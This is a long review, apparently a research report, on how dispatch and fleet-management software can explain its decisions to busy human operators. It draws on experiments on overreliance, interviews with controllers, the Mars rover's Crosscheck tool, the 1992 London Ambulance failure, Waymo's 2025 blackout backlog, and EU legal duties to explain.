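On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance. On the largest, a 50 × 50 grid, it reduced overreliance, because following a drawn path is far easier than solving such a maze. When the software instead gave the same path as a long written list of moves, such as "left, up, right", the explanation was much harder to check, and people relied on wrong answers about as much as they did with no explanation.

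Making the mistake more obvious reduced overreliance further. In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. Overreliance was also lower when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the last experiment, people valued explanations more when they were easy to understand and when the maze was harder.

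Suppose an operator takes 10 seconds to check a decision by reading its explanation, one decision in 50 is wrong, and each wrong decision delays a job by five minutes. Skipping the check adds an average of 300 ÷ 50 = 6 seconds of delay per decision. If a second of the operator's time is worth as much as a second of delay, it makes sense to accept the decision without checking it. A better display that cuts the check to 4 seconds makes checking worthwhile. But if the software improves until only one decision in 500 is wrong, the average delay falls to 0.6 seconds, and even the faster check is no longer worth it. These figures are invented and assume that a check always finds the mistake, but they show why operators may read fewer explanations as the software gets better.

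Time pressure should strengthen this effect, because a busy operator gives up more by stopping to check. The drone study fits this prediction, since most people checked a single report but few checked two at once. The support is weak, though, because the researchers did not set out to vary the time available.

The vehicle-choice experiment from 2024 fits less well. The fuller display seems to have made the software's reasoning easier to follow, since people decided faster and reported less effort, yet they caught no more mistakes. They may have used the easier display to agree more quickly rather than to check more carefully. The type of mistake could also explain the difference. The error in the maze was a line drawn through a wall, while the error in the vehicle task was often a missing symbol, which people could notice only by comparing the chart with the map. An explanation may therefore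 need to make mistakes easy to see as well as make the reasons easier to read.

The same study cites earlier experiments in which participants had a second task to do at the same time, and graded warnings, such as "potentially too high" and "too high", worked better than a simple alarm. A quick cue may be more useful to people who have no time for a full check, which would explain why the students, with only one task, gained nothing from the confidence labels. None of the maze, drone or vehicle-choice experiments changed only the time allowed, so they cannot show how many seconds an operator needs before an explanation starts to help.

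Dispatch explanations are often harder to check than a path through a maze, because confirming how well an alternative would work can mean solving the whole dispatch problem again. An explanation is easiest to check when it refers to something the operator can see or already knows. If the on-screen reason for passing over a robot is a flat battery, but the operator has just watched it leave the charger, the mistake is obvious.

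### Choosing which explanations to show

If operators can't check everything, the software has to show them fewer explanations or help them choose what to check. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang showed details only when a drone's confidence was low. In the vehicle-choice experiment, half of the recommendations carried the 90% label and half the 60% label, so in 100 missions the 50 low-confidence recommendations would include 20 of the 25 mistakes. Showing explanations only for those 50 would halve the reading but give operators no explanation for the other five mistaken recommendations.

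That calculation works only if the confidence figures are accurate. In the two-event drone video with short labels, the software left out the details because both drones had high confidence figures, although one drone was wrong. A fleet manager that optimises a plan may have no measure of confidence at all. It could use the gap between its plan and the next best one, but a large gap does not mean that the data are right. In the *CE-MRS* tests, the ambulance with the impossible speed would have looked like a very clear choice. To catch that kind of mistake, a list of unusual inputs would be a better trigger for showing the details.

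Showing explanations only on request takes the least attention while nothing seems wrong. However, the operator then has to notice problems without help, which is hard when a bad decision looks normal on the map. Requesting an explanation also adds a step at the busiest moments.

Another option is to send all the explanations to a program that picks out the important ones. *Towards Explainability for a Civilian UAV Fleet Management using an Agent-based Approach* (Mualla, Najjar and colleagues, 2019) presents a design for such a filter for delivery drones. Drones near a package coordinate to select which one will take it, based on factors such as distance, battery and other packages they are already carrying. Each drone sends its explanations to an assistant program, which gives the operator a summary. The operator can open the full set at any time.

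One of their examples is a true prioritisation decision. A drone carries packages for a house and a school, each 20 minutes away, and has enough battery for 22 minutes of flight. Only the school has a charger, so the drone goes there first. The explanation takes one sentence, and the operator can check it against the flight times, the battery level and the charger's location. If the battery were full, the filter could reasonably leave the explanation out, because the order would hardly matter.

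In a 2019 paper, Mualla and colleagues proposed an experiment comparing people who receive no explanations, all explanations or only filtered ones while supervising drones. Participants would also fill in a spreadsheet, and the researchers would measure how much of it they finished. This would be a good way to measure how much attention explanations take from other work, but the paper has no results. A fair test would also have to count the mistakes that the filter hid, because an operator can finish more of the spreadsheet by missing problems.

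Software can also limit which decisions it brings to a person. *Influence of Global Explanations on Human Supervision and Trust in Agent* (Pandeva, 2024), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, uses a simulated firefighting robot that makes most decisions itself. It asks a person for help when a score for moral sensitivity is above a threshold, for instance when it has to choose between putting out a fire and evacuating a victim. The person can also step in at any time.

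Forty people took part, in two groups of 20. One group received explanations of how each factor had contributed to the score in that case. The other received a statement of how often the score passes the threshold in similar conditions. The groups did not differ significantly in their trust in the robot, their satisfaction with the explanations or how often they overruled it. With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate difference. It also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind helped.

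Some of the general statements were also poor reasons. In one example, the robot says it is handing over a decision because the score is above the threshold, then adds that this happens in 30.77% of such cases. A reader could conclude that the robot normally decides for itself in such cases, and would still not know why this one was different. Similarly, telling a dispatcher that "urgent jobs usually get the nearest vehicle" does not explain why a particular urgent job did not.

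The robot in the thesis tells people to take as much time as they need, which a moving fleet seldom allows. Pandeva cites earlier research finding that people under stress and a heavy workload seldom read explanations. A study in a busy control room might therefore also find no difference between the two kinds of explanation, but because operators seldom read either.

### Ranking the robots that need attention

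Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Scaled Autonomy*, tried a different approach, which directs the operator to a robot instead of explaining what it is doing. Their software first watches a person manage four robots and records which one the person chooses to control. From these choices it learns to give each robot a score, *s*, for how much it needs attention. The model assumes that the person picks robot *i* with probability

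*e*^*s*(*i*) ÷ (the sum of *e*^*s*(*j*) over all the robots *j*).

If four robots have scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, for example, the chances are about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. The scores are relative because a person who helps one robot may also have wanted to help another but could not do both. In simulations with 12 robots, a simpler model that treated every robot left alone as not needing help matched the correct first choice 32% of the time, compared with 79% for the relative model.

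Twelve people then managed 12 simulated robots, with and without software choosing which robot they controlled. The robots had to cross rooms full of hazards, and the team of person and robots scored significantly higher with the software. People also found the work easier, rating it 4.50 out of 7 with the software and 2.92 without. They felt more successful too, but the difference was no longer significant once they had seen their scores.

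In a pilot version, the software highlighted the robot it recommended and left the choice to the person. People tended to find this confusing and preferred the software to switch them to that robot automatically. Reading and judging a suggestion can use up some of the attention it is meant to save. Automatic switching avoids this but takes away the operator's choice of which robot to help first, and that prioritisation may need explaining.

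The approach would need changes to work for dispatch. The robots in the experiment were in separate rooms and could not get in each other's way, and the model scores each robot without regard to the others. In a warehouse, a robot that looks stuck may be waiting for another one that looks fine. The software also copies the person it learned from, so if that person tends to overlook a certain kind of problem with four robots, the software will probably overlook it with twelve.

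### Plans that change while the operator reads

In one of the 2026 *HECTOR* simulations by Wang and colleagues, the software replanned 12 times in about three minutes, or about once every 15 seconds, while an operator was actively setting priorities. Each replan took 0.36 seconds on average and never more than 0.87. At that rate, an explanation that takes half a minute to read could be two plans out of date by the time the operator finishes it.

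Some of the operator's changes also take time to show because the software does not interrupt tasks that have already started. Raising a job's priority may have no visible effect until other robots are free. An operator who does not know this could think the command had failed and send another. A short message such as "starts when team 3 finishes" would prevent that and would stay true through most replans.

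At one point, the operator asked for a task to have higher priority but also assigned ten of the robots needed for it to a different task. The software displayed the conflict and prompted the operator to choose between the two requests, and the operator chose the higher priority. This kind of explanation is useful for a moving fleet because it appears only when the operator has a decision to make, and it names the two options. However, the simulations measured the robots' performance and the planning time, not the operator's workload or understanding.

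## Interviews with operators and tools in daily use

In interviews, operators mostly want an explanation when the software's choice surprises them, or later, when they have to account for what happened. While traffic is moving, many would accept a few words or none. Much of this evidence comes from related jobs, such as air traffic control, and from small groups of interviewees.

### When air traffic controllers want a reason

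For *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (2025), Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues interviewed eight licensed air traffic controllers (ATCOs) from four countries online, for 2 to 3.5 hours each. The controllers had nearly eight years' experience on average, and three were also instructors. The researchers asked them to imagine a busy sector at peak time, in which AI software had detected a conflict between aircraft and proposed turning one and changing the altitude of another. They then went through 11 situations and asked whether the controller would accept the advice and would need an explanation.

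| Situation | Controllers who wanted an explanation |
|---|---|
| Writing a report afterwards | 8 of 8 |
| Justifying the decision to a supervisor | 7 |
| Learning from the software | 6 |
| Seeing different advice for two similar conflicts | 6 |
| Disagreeing with the advice | 4 |
| Doubting the software because it is new | 1, and 2 more on request |
| Agreeing with the advice | 1, on request |

The controllers ranked the two situations at the top of this table as the least important to their work. They ranked safety first, although with only eight people the differences could be due to chance. A company that only counted requests for explanations might therefore build a good tool for writing reports and neglect live decisions. Two controllers also liked the idea that AI could word a report to protect them, but such a report might not be faithful.

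One of the 11 situations involved a true prioritisation decision. The software kept dealing with higher aircraft first, although lower ones were equally urgent. "If there is any to be prioritized, I need to know why," one controller said. Another thought the software should break these ties by objective criteria such as time or speed.

For live work, the controllers suggested a "Why?" button to show a short text or highlight the relevant aircraft on the radar screen. They wanted to be able to switch explanations off, and one said keywords would be enough. Another wanted any explanation to appear at least two to three minutes before a conflict alert. For reviews after a shift, they preferred more detail alongside a replay of the radar picture. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023) similarly recommends giving air traffic controllers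 information when there is no conflict and they are less busy.

Controllers who agree with the advice would rarely press a "Why?" button, so they could miss the explanation when they and the software had made the same mistake. The button might not persuade sceptics either, since five of the eight controllers saw no need for explanations from software they did not yet trust, and one said that distrust would make any explanation hard to believe.

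The controllers were predicting how they would behave with software they had only imagined. Interviews like these are good for finding out what people think they need, but they can't show whether a button would lead to better decisions. Fennedy and colleagues themselves cite two earlier studies in which controllers preferred a version with no explanation.

In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers thought aloud as they watched two software agents handle simulated traffic, on a display that showed which aircraft each agent treated as relevant. One agent treated a fast aircraft catching up with a slower one as a risk. A controller pointed out that it was gaining at only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". At that speed, closing a gap of 10 nautical miles would take 50 minutes. The display showed enough for an expert to see that the agent was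 too cautious, even though it gave no reasons for the agent's decision. A dispatch screen could similarly mark the jobs and vehicles that affected an assignment.

*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) reports that pilots who discussed AI support for choosing an airport also mainly wanted to know how the information fitted their own plans, rather than how the AI worked. Four wondered how the software weighted its criteria, and five valued being able to edit them. In the two-vehicle example, the equivalent would be to show the operator job A's weight of three and let them change it.

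### Questions about robots that wait

Brandao, Mansouri and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in Multi-Agent Path/Motion Planning*, collected questions about software that plans the paths of many robots at once. They interviewed four specialists, two of whom worked on warehouses, one on mining, construction and transport, and one on computer games. Ten other experts then filled in a questionnaire and suggested additions, which brought the list to 23 "why" questions in five groups.

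| Subject | Example |
|---|---|
| The plan | Why did this robot wait for that one? |
| The measure of success | Why is this plan not the best possible? |
| Patterns over many plans | Why does this robot always go first? |
| The algorithm | Why does it take so long to find a path? |
| The design of the fleet | Why do I need this many robots? |

Most explanation methods for fleets explain one plan at a time. To explain why a robot always goes first, the software would need records of many plans, and the cause might be a setting that looks harmless in any single case.

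The taxonomy also sorts the possible answers by whether the cause lies in the plan itself, the problem the software had to solve, the algorithm, or what happened when the robots carried out the plan. A robot may have right of way because the site gave it a higher priority, which is part of the problem, or because the planner put the robots in that order to compute the plan, which is part of the algorithm. "Robot 12 had priority" would be true in both cases, but only the first reflects a decision by somebody at the site that robot 12 mattered more. An operator who wants to change the order needs to know which case applies.

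The researchers showed the ten experts some sample explanations. One gave the weight a robot would have needed to get the expected path, like the weight of 5 in the two-vehicle example. Several experts criticised the samples for concentrating on one robot and wanted to know how the others would be affected. Experts also said that congestion often starts with a single event, such as a robot blocking a path, and that an explanation should identify it. An operator who learns that robot 30 is waiting for robot 12 may have to ask about several more robots before finding the one that has broken down.

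Participants expected that many true explanations of real planners' choices would be about the algorithm, for example that it discarded an option too early. Such explanations are hard to compute and of little use to someone without technical training. The mining specialist doubted that explanations were the most urgent need where people work beside robots, and argued for robots that move as people expect, so that people don't need explanations.

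According to the warehouse specialists, site engineers are the most likely to ask questions on the spot, because they may have to repair a robot or close off an area while thousands of other robots keep moving. But the participants were researchers and developers, and Brandao and colleagues name studies with site engineers as a next step. The list is a good guide to the questions people could ask, but it doesn't show how often warehouse staff ask them or whether they have time to read the answers.

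### Who runs a driverless mine

Komatsu's *What people and skills are required for a FrontRunner AHS operation?* describes staffing for the company's driverless haulage system. Komatsu, which sells the system, says that a truck running around the clock normally needs five drivers to cover shifts and time off, while one controller per shift supervises the whole driverless fleet. It does not give the size of that fleet.

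Chirgwin found that driverless operations needed more people in the control room than conventional ones. The additions included technical support and a new role called the builder, who helps keep the digital model of the mine up to date and takes some radio calls. At one mine, the builder took over some of the controller's tasks after the growing number of trucks made it obvious that the controller was overloaded. Some controllers also ran trucks with drivers alongside the driverless ones. Komatsu's figure of a single controller may be accurate for that job title, but it is a poor measure of the labour needed to supervise the trucks.

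A controller puzzled by an assignment could ask the builder or a control system specialist. In Chirgwin's averages, each role was responsible for 13 of the 232 fleet-system tasks. The list covers duties and does not show whom controllers actually call or how long they wait for an answer.

Training affects how much of an explanation a controller can use. Experienced controllers moving to driverless trucks often waited two to three months for the manufacturer's course. Until then, they learned from colleagues, who could teach only the functions they used themselves. At one mine, controllers also seemed to lose authority over some decisions when the control room moved to a city, and an explanation is less useful to someone who can't change the plan.

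Chirgwin observed control rooms that used systems from two major suppliers, so the findings probably reflect more than one company's software. Australia also had 44% of the world's 183 publicly reported fleets of autonomous and semi-autonomous mining equipment up to 2022, according to *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*.

The information needed for an explanation may also be spread over several screens. Man, Åström and Ziobro (2022) describe in *Understanding Challenges of Integrating Automation Solutions for Underground Mining* how each vendor supplies its machines with its own remote stations. If a loader from one company is holding up a truck from another, the truck's screen may show only that the truck is waiting. All three researchers work for ABB, which sells automation to mines and so has an interest in connecting these systems, but the problem they describe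 is plausible.

### Drivers who know more than the dispatcher

Stahl, Donmez and Jamieson followed up their earlier work on distrust with four weeks at a Nevada gold mine in 2011, which they reported in *Analysis of the Interaction between Human Operator and Automated Dispatch*. Dispatch software sent assignments to a touchscreen in each truck, and drivers could request a different assignment. The researchers held four discussions with five drivers each and collected 86 questionnaires, which used a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (strongly agree).

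| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| I like being able to reassign myself | 6.31 |
| In general, I agree with the assignments | 5.27 |
| Confirmation of a reassignment takes too long | 5.05 |
| I have to reassign myself several times per shift | 4.35 |
| Better assignments are sometimes possible | 4.28 |
| The system reacts well to sudden changes | 3.86 |

Many of the complaints were about information the software lacked. A shovel has to move regularly as it digs into the bank, and each move can take several minutes. The dispatch system did not allow for this and kept sending trucks, so a queue built up and drivers asked for other work. Of the 86 drivers, 68 wanted to report the state of a shovel and 66 wanted to report blocked roads. Some also wanted to see how many trucks were heading for each shovel.

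An explanation could have exposed this kind of error by stating the software's assumptions, such as "shovel 2 is loading", but the drivers could already see that the shovel had stopped. They needed a quick way to tell the software, which is why Stahl and colleagues recommend using drivers as sensors. A driverless truck has nobody aboard to notice, so the controller has to rely on cameras, alarms or a radio call.

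The study also shows the limits of relying on drivers' own accounts. In the discussions, drivers often began with fairly positive opinions and grew more critical as they talked, and they repeatedly complained about assignments they disagreed with. Yet on the questionnaire they generally agreed with their assignments, with a score of 4.35. They may have remembered a few bad assignments even though they agreed with most. The questionnaire score also doesn't measure how many reassignments drivers made, which the system's log could have shown. Drivers saw only one truck's work at a time, so they could not always tell whether an odd assignment helped the rest of the fleet.

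Independent counts of overrides by the people who supervise whole fleets would be better evidence, but neither Chirgwin's results nor Komatsu's description includes them. The warehouse specialists whom Brandao and colleagues interviewed gave no such figures, and Waymo's staffing figures do not cover dispatchers. Ports, warehouses and taxi companies could supply much of the missing data from their own logs by counting how often staff question an assignment, how often they change it and how often the change helps.

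### Crosscheck, built for daily planning

NASA's Perseverance rover has a tool that explains scheduling decisions as part of routine work. Scheduling a single vehicle is only a related task, but the rover's activities compete for time, energy and equipment much as jobs compete for a fleet's vehicles. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020), written by the tool's developers, describes how Crosscheck shows planners on Earth why the software left an activity out of the schedule.

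The scheduler takes activities in order of priority, gives each one a time if it can, and never moves it afterwards. An activity fails if those ahead of it have left no suitable time. Crosscheck first looks for the point at which the activity stopped fitting. Suppose the 64th activity fails. Crosscheck runs the scheduler again with only the first 32 activities and the failed one. If the activity now fits, the problem arises later, so Crosscheck tries the first 48. Otherwise, it tries the first 16. It halves the range each time and finds the point in about six runs.

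Crosscheck then works out why the activity did not fit there. Each constraint allows the activity at certain times, for example when the robotic arm is free or after a drive has finished. The software checks the constraints one by one, then in pairs, then in threes, until it finds the smallest group with no time in common. Seven kinds of constraint give only 127 combinations to check. In realistic plans the group never contained more than three constraints, which is much less to read than the roughly ten requirements in a typical conflict from the Airbus prototype.

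In one example, an activity had to wait for another to make progress, but this did not happen within the waiting activity's permitted hours. The planner could extend those hours or move the other activity. These explanations are faithful because Crosscheck runs the scheduler itself and reports the constraints that stopped it. This is much easier because the scheduler uses a simple method that never changes an earlier choice. The developers chose that method because the rover's computer is thousands of times slower than a laptop, not because the method is easy to explain.

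Energy shortages are harder to explain because many activities may have contributed. Crosscheck lists everything that used energy before a chosen moment, with the largest consumer first. In one case, the top entries were 232 watt-hours to warm the driving mechanisms and 162 to warm the arm. But the list includes activities from before the battery was last full, which cannot have caused a later shortage. A planner could therefore move the largest consumer on the list and gain nothing. Agrawal and colleagues planned to correct this.

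Planners tried the tool every week during its development. According to its developers, the planners could usually tell what to change just from the short note attached to a failed activity. Newcomers found terms such as "valid intervals" unfamiliar and needed to know that the scheduler works in order of priority. This feedback is useful for improving the screen, but it includes no success rate or comparison with planners working without the tool.

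### What daily use has required

Since October 2023, a scheduler on the rover has been able to change the plan during the day. Before sending the plan, planners on Earth still use Crosscheck to find activities that will not fit, according to *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025). *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that the onboard scheduler had run more than 400 plans over more than 700 Martian days by December 2025.

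The Mars 2020 rover reschedules about 16 times per Martian day on average and has done so as many as 55 times in one day. Sending a full record of every step would take up too much of its limited link to Earth. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) describes how the rover instead sends a summary of the schedule, including the starting conditions, which engineers use to rerun the same scheduling code on Earth. They can then examine each step as if the rover had recorded it. A fleet operator could save storage in the same way, provided it kept the exact version of the software along with the inputs.

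Introducing the onboard planner took a lot of staff time. Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, reports that more than 150 people took a course with over ten hours of material. If they all attended everything, that is at least 1,500 hours, or just under four hours for each of the first 400 plans. The course covered the whole new way of working, so explanations account for only part of it. For about six months, each team also had a specialist in the room who knew how the planner behaved. A hospital with a dozen robots could hardly provide the same training and support, although its software would probably be simpler.

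From October 2023 to early 2025, staff filed 25 incident reports related to the new system, out of 159 for the whole mission. Six concerned activities that failed, and in some cases the activity had only missed its expected time allocation. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports an informal analysis in which 96% of optional activities went ahead, so few planners may have had to ask why one was dropped. However, incident reports leave out any confusion that staff sorted out among themselves, and all these figures come from the organisation that built the system.

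The team also made the planner's behaviour easier to predict, which reduced the need for explanations. At first, activities could start early or late but had to stay in the order that people had set. Connell and colleagues considered the extra development work worthwhile because it helped to build trust, which had often been harder than writing the software. The restriction also reduced performance because the planner could not use spare time and energy as fully. Waldram writes that once staff were used to the system, lifting the restriction became the highest strategic priority apart from urgent repairs and updates to procedures. The rover can now reorder activities within limits set by human planners and add optional ones when it has spare time and power.

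## Failures, court cases and legal duties to explain

After a serious failure or in a lawsuit, investigators and judges can demand information that companies otherwise keep private. Their records give some of the most detailed accounts of what caused wrong dispatch decisions. But they cover the most serious failures and disputes, so they can't be used to estimate how often dispatch systems fail.

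### London, October 1992

At 7 a.m. on 26 October 1992, the London Ambulance Service began relying fully on a computer system that chose which ambulance to send to each emergency. By the next afternoon, staff had returned to a partly manual method. A three-person inquiry presented its findings in South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993). Ambulance dispatch is only a related task, because every vehicle had a human crew, but the software made the same kind of choice as a fleet manager.

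The service had about 300 emergency ambulances and took up to 1,600 emergency calls a day. Tracking equipment reported each ambulance's position by radio, and crews pressed buttons on a terminal to report whether they were free. The software then proposed the nearest ambulance that its records showed as available. If that ambulance was within 11 minutes of the incident, the call taker could send it at once. A specialist allocator had to decide only if no ambulance was that close.

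The records were often wrong. Radio signals failed in some places, channels became overloaded at shift changes, and some crews took a different vehicle from the one assigned or did not press the right buttons. During earlier trials, an error in a formula had made the software miss every 53rd vehicle. The inquiry team believed that bad data about positions and availability caused most wrong allocations, although the software also made some errors.

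Suppose ambulance 1 is 4 minutes from a patient, but the crew's message that they are free never arrived. Ambulance 2 is 9 minutes away and correctly recorded as free. The software proposes ambulance 2, and because it is less than 11 minutes away, the call taker can send it without an allocator looking at the case. "Ambulance 2 is the nearest one available" would be a faithful explanation, but it would hide the mistake. "Ambulance 1 is closer, but its crew last reported 50 minutes ago, when they were busy" would be more useful, because it would show staff which crew to call. The 11-minute rule sent cases to allocators when the software had found no ambulance close by, so it did not flag mistakes like this one.

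Before 26 October, staff could correct many such errors. They had paper copies of the calls, and each of London's three divisions had an allocator working with a radio operator. Staff could also update a vehicle's status by hand and override the software's proposal. That day, managers took away the paper, separated the allocators from the radio operators, ran all of London as one area and told staff to use only the software's proposals. They also asked staff to keep voice contact with crews to a minimum, so many wrong or duplicate allocations went uncorrected.

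Errors then caused more errors. The software sent several ambulances to one incident, which left fewer for other calls. If a status message was missing, incidents that already had an ambulance went back on the waiting list. Warnings about inconsistent data piled up in no order of importance and scrolled off the top of the screen. The growing lists slowed the computers, and unanswered warnings generated new ones. At one point, someone cleared the queue of warnings to speed up the system, which probably left more patients without an ambulance. People rang back to ask where their ambulance was, and at the peak, callers waited about ten minutes on average for an answer.

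Managers changed the layout of the room, the staff's roles, the paper records and the rules for overriding on the same morning, so nobody can separate the effect of a lack of explanations from the effects of those changes. The case does support the narrower conclusion that the main change was in the staff, who had become much less able to notice and correct errors. The inquiry team found no relevant change to the software in the preceding weeks, and on both days the service carried fewer emergency patients than the average for that month. When staff went back to choosing ambulances by contacting the nearest station, the system worked reasonably well for a week, until an unrelated programming error crashed it on 4 November.

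According to the South West Thames Regional Health Authority report, the design required staff to have absolute confidence in the software, which would have worked less well if they had regularly second-guessed it. The inquiry team recommended bringing automatic proposals back only in a late phase, and at first only as suggestions to human allocators.

Three investigators and three assistants took about three months to reconstruct the failure. They also examined purchasing, training and management, so explaining the dispatch decisions alone would have taken less time. Their account explains the general pattern but not why a particular patient got a particular ambulance. The health secretary answered questions in Parliament about the findings on 25 February 1993, four months after the failure (Hansard, 1993). Press reports had linked as many as 20 deaths to the failure, but no coroner had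 blamed the service for a death in any of the 26 cases considered since November 1991.

### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Fortune (2025) reported that some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at or in the middle of junctions, and other drivers had to swerve around the cars.

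Waymo gave its own account in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that the choice is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many confirmation requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some delayed responses added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service, had the cars pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in batches.

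These requests were about how to drive, not which passenger came first. The case matters for dispatch because one event made many vehicles need human help at once. Waymo's later figure of one agent on duty for every 43 cars would be reasonable if cars needed help at unrelated times, but we can infer little from it about a day when cars across a whole district need help together.

An invented example shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. Suppose ten agents each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. If 30 requests a minute arrive for 20 minutes, 200 are still waiting at the end, and the last car in the queue waits 10 minutes. If each agent also spends 10 seconds reading an explanation before answering each request, the team can answer only 15 a minute. After 20 minutes, 300 requests are waiting, and the last car's wait doubles to 20 minutes. Reading explanations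 would also lengthen waits in any control room that is already short of time.

Waymo's account includes no figures for requests, waiting times or agents on duty, and the company had an interest in stressing how unusual the power cut was. Its admission that its confirmation procedure contributed to the delays is more convincing. Waymo had introduced the procedure early on as a precaution and had not yet adapted it to the size of its fleet.

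The company's remedy was to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. A dispatch centre could similarly reduce its questions by explaining a shared cause once. If a broken lift delays 40 hospital deliveries, one message about the lift is more useful than 40 explanations.

### The drivers who sued Uber and Ola

Most court cases about how work is allocated have concerned explanations for workers. A group of London drivers, supported by their union, took Uber and its rival Ola to court in Amsterdam under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about how software reached a decision that significantly affected them, if no human was involved. The drivers asked, among other things, how Uber matches drivers with passengers in batches, how it sets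 fares, and how Ola calculates the probability that a driver is committing fraud.

In 2021, the first court rejected the drivers' request about ride allocation because it did not think allocation affected them significantly, according to BDK Advokati's *Dutch court clarifies the limits to the right of access*. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed and granted most of the drivers' requests. According to Metikoš's legal commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023), the companies had to disclose the factors in a decision and the overall weight of each, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons.

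A list of factors and weights can still leave out the reason for a particular assignment. In the two-vehicle example, the driver of vehicle 1 would learn from it that urgent waiting counts three times as much, but not that vehicle 2 was too far from job B. A fuller answer might reveal where another driver was, so the company would have to protect that person's privacy.

According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber argued that the information included trade secrets about its fraud checks, and that disclosing it would help people evade the checks and give competitors an advantage. The court did not accept this as a reason to withhold everything. Metikoš explains that Uber and Ola could disclose part of the information and still protect their secrets.

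The court also held that the right applies only to decisions made entirely by software. A person's involvement counts only if they have the authority and competence to change the decision. Approval by someone who accepts every assignment without looking would therefore not count, which is one legal consequence of automation bias. Metikoš criticises the limit because software can play a crucial part in a decision even when a person makes the final choice. Austria's data protection authority has granted a request for information about a decision that was not fully automated.

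Winning in court did not guarantee drivers a usable explanation. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, reports that Uber had one month to comply. In October 2023, the court found that Uber had still not complied in a case about two drivers whom its software had dismissed, and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) adds that Uber would owe another €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance (€584,000 equals 146 days at that rate). These penalties concerned dismissals, not the allocation of rides. The April rulings settled what drivers were entitled to know about allocation, but they do not show what drivers eventually received or whether it helped them.

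### Foodinho's couriers

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante Privacy, gained direct access to the software of Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, and found the systems for scoring couriers and assigning orders, according to QuotidianoPiù (2024). The authority therefore did not have to rely on the company's own description.

One of these systems gave each courier an "excellence" score, which QuotidianoPiù describes as a combination of four measures over 28 days, with recent work counting for more. A score like this is fairly easy to explain. A courier whose score has dropped needs to know which measures changed, on which days, and by how much. Order assignments can be harder to explain because they may also depend on other couriers and orders.

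Italy's privacy authority fined Foodinho €2.6 million in June 2021 and gave it 60 days to start correcting the faults and another 90 to finish reworking its algorithms (Garante Privacy, *Abstract of Italian SA’s order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l*). In November 2024, the authority fined the company another €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 couriers. Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) reports that the violations included standardised messages to couriers whose accounts the company had blocked. Such a message may meet a formal duty to inform someone without giving the reason for the decision.

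Foodinho did not contest the 2024 order and paid a reduced fine. It asked for more time because of the technical complexity of the changes, and the authority gave it another 90 days, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. The extension gives some idea of the engineering work involved, but it is a poor measure of what explanations cost because the order also required other changes, including a right to have a person intervene in the software's decisions.

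The largest penalty of this kind came in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million for deactivating drivers' accounts without human involvement, according to *Automated decisions* by CNIL, the French data protection authority. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations, according to a report on Euronext. The case shows how much automated decisions about workers can cost a company, but because it concerned deactivations rather than job assignments, the fine is not a valid estimate of the legal risk of an unexplained dispatch decision.

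### What EU law requires, and from when

Three sets of EU rules now bear on dispatch, and they give different people different rights.

| Law | Who gets information | What they can learn | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | People significantly affected by a fully automated decision | How the software reached the decision | Since May 2018 |
| Platform Work Directive | People who work through a digital platform | The main factors and their relative importance, and the reasons for individual decisions | In national law by 2 December 2026 |
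| AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Organisations that use the system and the people who oversee it | How to interpret its output, and when to override it | 2 August 2026 in the original Act |

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches police, firefighters or medical aid, or sets priorities for dispatching them. It also includes AI that allocates tasks to workers according to their behaviour or personal traits. Neither entry covers software that only assigns jobs to warehouse robots. Ambulance dispatch software that follows a simple rule, such as the nearest-available rule London used in 1992, could fall outside the Act because its preamble excludes systems based only on rules that people have written.

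For high-risk systems, Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires enough transparency for users to interpret the output and use it properly. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. London Ambulance Service staff had almost none of this transparency or control on 26 October 1992. Neither article sets a time limit for an overseer to understand a decision, so a manufacturer could provide a thorough manual and still leave an allocator unable to work out, during a call, why the nearest ambulance was not on its way.

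In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these duties. For listed uses such as emergency dispatch, they would apply from 2 December 2027 at the latest. The postponement takes effect only once the European Parliament and the member states have adopted it, so an emergency service has to plan by the date in the Act as amended. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

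Article 86 of the Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The first draft of the Act had no such right, as Metikoš pointed out in 2023. A patient harmed by a late ambulance might use the right to ask how the software had ranked the call. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium, notes in a manual that Article 86 does not specify what information an explanation must contain.

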